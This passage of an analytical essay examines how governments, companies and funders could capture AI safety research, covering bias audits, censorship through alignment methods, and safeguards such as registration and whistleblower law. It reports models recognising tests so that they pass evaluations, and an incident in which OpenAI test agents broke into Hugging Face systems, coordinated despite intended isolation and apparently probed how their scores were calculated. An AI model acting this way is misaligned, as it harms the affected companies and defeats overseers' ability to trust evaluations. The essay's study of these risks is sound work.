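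Measurements of political bias also depend heavily on how the tester sets them up. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 70 political statements under 13 conditions, ten times each, for 63,700 responses. Twelve of the conditions began with an instruction to adopt an outlook, such as radical left-wing economics or hardline social authoritarianism. These instructions accounted for about 88 percent of the variation in answers on economics and 93 percent on social questions, while differences between the models accounted for less than 3 percent.

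The team had chosen outlooks from across the political range, so a large effect was partly built in. Another group, whose work Bućan and colleagues cite, kept the model's assigned outlook fixed, varied the wording of the questions, and found that differences between models explained more than 90 percent of the variation. Both studies may be accurate, but a government could cite the study of wording to blame a company for a biased chatbot, or the study of instructions to excuse it.

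Findings about what an AI agent did are harder to distort than findings about values, because investigators can usually establish whether it copied itself or entered a computer without permission. Even so, testing has become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. A model may pass because it is safe or because it recognised the test, and an official with a reassuring doctrine will be tempted to assume that it is safe.

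### The companies that own the models and the governments that want them

A researcher who needs a company's permission to study its best model is exposed to whatever pressure the company is under. Jeannot gives a reason to expect this dependence to grow. If AI systems take over more research work, he argues, institutions will have less reason to spend years training scientists, and fewer people will be able to understand and correct what the systems produce. This is a forecast, but a field with fewer independent experts would be easier to mislead.

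The companies' wealth also gives them some independence. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use despite the Pentagon's sanctions, which a university department funded by one ministry could hardly have done. But a company that resists a government over a contract may still suppress a finding that would embarrass the company.

Usefulness to the state protected Soviet physicists. Governments badly want AI, so usefulness would probably also protect alignment research on how to make AI systems obey. Officials have less reason to protect alignment research on how an obedient system could help a government spy on or mislead its citizens.

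Secrecy is another weakness. It is sometimes justified, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a laboratory is withholding instructions for a weapon, protecting its reputation or pleasing an official.

### A censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann, two researchers in Munich, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. A method that stops a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They count such a restriction as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or when it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge it.

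Their paper sorts alignment methods by when a developer applies them. Before training, a developer can filter the text the model will learn from. After this initial training, people can rate the model's answers, or the developer can write guidelines, and further training then makes the model favour the approved kind of answer. Once the model is in use, the developer can add hidden instructions or separate programs that block particular answers.

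| | Filtering the training text | Further training | Controls during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The original training process | The model's internal parameters | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

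A censor therefore faces a tradeoff between thoroughness and convenience. A model trained without any text about an event can't describe it unless someone supplies the information later, but retraining a large model from scratch is extremely expensive. A hidden instruction costs almost nothing and takes effect at once, but the model still contains the information it has been told to leave out.

Ball and Hackemann find examples at every stage. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Chinese engineers filter problematic material out of training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. Censored text can also affect developers who never meant to use it. Western models have been shown to avoid some subjects when prompted in simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text in that script. The refusal questions that Chinese regulators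 require are an example from the training stage. Journalists also saw censorship during use, when the Chinese model Yi-large produced an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replaced it with a refusal.

They also give the American example of Elon Musk, who publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok, his company's chatbot, that he disagreed with. The chatbot's tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions, and some of these changes led it to praise Hitler. The episode shows that an owner can easily change a model's politics but can get a result very different from the one intended.

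This evidence shows more clearly that governments and owners use these methods than that alignment research has made censorship more effective. Musk's company did not need a recent discovery to write an instruction, and censors used keyword lists long before chatbots existed. In several cases, outside observers could only guess which method had produced the refusal. The argument is strongest for research that makes refusals more precise and harder to evade. China's standard requires chatbots to answer permitted questions about politics while refusing forbidden ones. Better alignment methods make that possible, whereas a crude filter blocks every mention of Chinese politics.

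A determined government can ban a foreign model without using alignment methods, as China has done, but that leaves people without a service they want. A censored model still provides the service while quietly omitting things. In democracies, courts and constitutions may offer only partial protection. Ball and Hackemann accept that the US constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship, but note that it may also protect a private owner who manipulates a model.

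A libertarian could take Ball and Hackemann's warning further and conclude that alignment research should stop. Adults can write a dangerous pamphlet in a word processor, and nobody expects Microsoft to inspect it. On this view, tricks that defeat a model's safeguards are worth keeping because they let people get around censorship. Ball and Hackemann reject a halt because unaligned models could help criminals and terrorists, and because mistakes become more dangerous as systems act with less supervision.

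They propose that companies show their alignment methods and data to independent auditors, and that researchers build tests for suppressed information and political bias across many countries. They also want competition between models, better public education, and research papers that discuss possible misuse more honestly. They concede that disclosure laws are little use when the state is the censor, so some tests would have to work without the developer's cooperation. Competition also helps only people who are free to choose another model.

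The proposed tests would let researchers check governments as well as companies. A government that censors chatbots would therefore have a motive to fund work on refusals and neglect work on measuring what the refusals hide.

### What makes the field hard to capture

Philanthropists and companies pay for a good deal of AI safety research, so when an official cancels a grant, the project may not end. Britain's Alignment Project is another source of money. But private funders can narrow a field too. If most donors expected a catastrophe and preferred tests that tend to find danger, their funding choices could make the published results more alarming than the evidence justified.

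Researchers can also post a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet reviewed, without an editor's approval. Soviet geneticists had to persuade colleagues abroad to criticise Lysenko for them, whereas scientists at Fudan University could publish their own unflattering results about Alibaba's model. But preprints don't help researchers whose contracts make their results confidential. The field also rewards some criticism of itself. Ball and Hackemann won an Outstanding Position Paper Award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the most important in AI, according to LMU's *Paper Alert* (2026).

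The best protection against a falsely reassuring doctrine may be a failure that outsiders can see. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. In August OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other.

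After that, it was hard to claim that loss of control was only a theory. Hugging Face had its own records and was free to publish what had happened, whereas a Soviet farm manager was not free to report a failed crop. Still, officials could interpret the break-in differently. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test calculated their scores, so one official might blame a badly designed test while another might call it a loss of control. A failure that never leaves a developer's computers also has no outside victim to report it. Nor do visible failures help against an alarmist doctrine, because its supporters can always attribute a long period without a disaster to luck.

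### What capture would look like

Capture would probably begin with something more mundane than a ban, such as an agency adopting a benchmark, or standard test, that defines a risk away. Suppose testers run an agent 1,000 times. In 40 runs it uses a computer without permission, and in 3 of those it also ignores an order to stop. A benchmark that counts every unauthorised action gives a failure rate of 4 percent, while one that counts only disobeyed orders gives 0.3 percent. If the agency switched to the narrower benchmark, the official risk would fall by more than 90 percent without any change in the agent.

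A topic might also lose its funding without anyone forbidding it, and research on how governments could abuse obedient AI is a likely candidate. Security agencies have little reason to pay for it, and companies that sell to governments have an incentive to avoid it. Students who see no jobs in the subject will choose another, and after ten years people will think it normal that nobody studies it.

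A finding might also go unpublished. A government institute could discover a serious flaw in an American model and tell only the company. The company might fix the flaw, which would make the public safer, but other researchers could not check their own models for it or learn how common it was.

Each of these has an innocent explanation, so outsiders would need measurements that could tell the difference.

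| Possible sign | What to measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark defines a risk away | The same models' scores under the old and new definitions | The old test raised too many false alarms |
| Nobody funds a topic | Its share of grants, compared with its importance to researchers in an anonymous survey | Earlier work on it led nowhere |
| A finding stays internal | Evaluations started and published, sorted by result and by the developer's country | The details would help an attacker |

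Funders could also publish how often they renew grants for teams with alarming results and for teams with reassuring ones. They would need many cases, because if 12 of 20 teams with reassuring results won renewal and only 8 of 20 with alarming ones did, chance could easily explain the gap. Funders would do best to start collecting these figures early, because a survey taken after years of pressure can't show what researchers thought before it.

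### Protections and their record

Having several funders has helped in the past. Levada could start again in 2003 because private clients would pay for his polls. But American firearm research shrank after Congress cut the CDC's money for it, even though the National Institute of Justice kept funding it. A second funder needs enough money to sustain the research, and it should not depend on the same politicians. Two agencies funded by the same Congress offer less protection than two independent funders.

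Legal independence works best when it comes with funding. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, has criticised official assumptions for decades. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to provide independent advice on science and technology, but the office closed in 1995 when Congress stopped funding it, although the law that established it was never repealed. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such law, and the government was able to drop bias from its remit with an announcement. With a law, ministers could still have changed the remit, but Parliament would have had to debate the change.

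Medicine provides the best evidence for guaranteed publication. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. A significant benefit appeared in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials, whose researchers had publicly registered their plans in advance. Ordinary care had also improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, so registration may not explain the whole change.

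An AI testing institute could similarly announce each evaluation before starting it and set a deadline for publishing at least a summary. It could withhold dangerous details for longer. The public could then count the missing results, which nobody outside the American centre can do now. An official could still press the institute not to begin a test, but would have to do so before anyone knew the result.

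Since 2012, US whistleblower law has protected federal employees who disclose that research has been suppressed or distorted, if they reasonably believe that this breaks the law, creates a serious danger to public safety or meets certain other grounds. A scientist at the US government's AI testing centre who saw an official rewrite a result that showed a danger could use this protection. But the board that decides many of these employees' appeals lacked enough members to issue decisions from January 2017 to March 2022, and a right that can take five years to enforce won't reassure people who depend on their salaries.

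Company employees have had less protection. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers, but it is too new to have much of a record. Whistleblower laws also depend on an identifiable wrong, so they can help a researcher whose manager hides a finding but do little for one whose manager prefers another project.

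### An international assessment without the United States

An international assessment makes it harder for one government to decide what the evidence shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, drew on more than 100 experts. Its advisory panel included representatives from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Britain, China, France, India and Saudi Arabia nominated representatives, but the United States did not. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The 2025 edition, however, had listed the US Commerce Department.

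Nobody has publicly explained the American decision. The government may have disliked the contents, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects, as it had just left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement.

The other governments that backed the report nominated advisers who gave technical feedback, but the independent writers had full control of the contents. Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line, which makes those summaries harder to disown but gives every government a chance to weaken them. The AI report gave up some of that authority for more freedom, and it appeared on schedule without the backing of its most powerful potential supporter.

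The International AI Safety Report still depends heavily on Britain. The British government commissioned it, and UK AISI provides operational support, according to the official press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026). The Canadian AI institute Mila shares the secretariat's work.

The 2026 edition also covers less than its predecessor. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio writes that the change followed extensive consultation, and a new UN scientific panel is supposed to consider the broader concerns. Britain had removed bias from UK AISI's remit a year earlier, which could suggest government influence, but the report kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy, which a government that cared only about security would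 probably have cut.

Its greater weakness is that it can only summarise research that others have released. If companies and government institutes withhold their most important results, even a panel of honest experts will produce a summary that omits them.

### What one researcher can do

A researcher who disagrees with an official doctrine can leave. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him valuable shares. After Vox reported on such agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. Leaving can free a researcher to speak, but it usually ends their access to the models. It also opens a post for someone more compliant, so a government that wants an institute to follow its doctrine may welcome the departure of critics.

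Public protest is safer in a group. The Soviet party could expel Joseph Rapoport, who held out alone in 1948, but the government needed some of the scientists who protested together against Lysenko in 1955. AI researchers with rare skills have some of the same protection. A doctoral student on a temporary visa has much less, so senior researchers can do more good by speaking first.

Protective colouring, or describing ordinary research in official language, lets a researcher continue the work. One drawback is that readers can no longer find it. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving papers neutral subject codes, as economists already do. A study that called a loss of control an "unplanned operation" would then still turn up in a search, unless officials also objected to the code.

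In *The Kolmogorov option*, published in August 2017, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended the quieter choice of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who lived through Stalin's terror without publicly opposing it. Kolmogorov did first-rate mathematics, founded schools for gifted children, discreetly protected Jewish colleagues and helped defend Moscow with his work on artillery. Aaronson thinks Kolmogorov judged that he could serve the truth better by protecting a small area of honest work than by starting a fight he would lose.

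Aaronson is pessimistic about what dissent achieves because, he writes, many authorities have absorbed the official ideology so deeply that they regard disagreement as a sin. To them, good evidence makes a dissenter look more cunning, and they can punish critics one at a time. He advises people to build "fortresses of truth" in subjects the authorities don't care about, make themselves useful where they can, and wait until the ideology is weak enough for many people to challenge it together.

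In 1936 Kolmogorov joined other mathematicians in testifying against his former teacher, Nikolai Luzin. By many accounts, the police had threatened to expose Kolmogorov's relationship with another man. He was cautious, but he did resist official doctrine on a technical question in 1940, when he published a paper supporting Mendelian genetics.

Readers of Aaronson's blog raised serious objections to his advice. One pointed out that people died because of Lysenko's theories, so even a small chance of stopping him might have justified the risk of speaking out. Another preferred the example of Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist who became an open dissident. A third imagined North Korean scientists giving their government nuclear missiles by following the advice. That reader could accept quiet cooperation only if it did not produce better tools of oppression.

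The objection about tools is especially awkward for alignment researchers, because a method that makes models obey could be such a tool. They also lack Kolmogorov's main advantage, which was that Stalin's officials had little interest in the foundations of probability. Every major government now has opinions about AI. Officials might still ignore someone working on the mathematics of learning, but they would not ignore someone who tests whether chatbots repeat official falsehoods.

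Granovetter's threshold model suggests that somebody may have to take the first risk before others can follow, but an anonymous survey could show people that they agree with each other without requiring anyone to go first.
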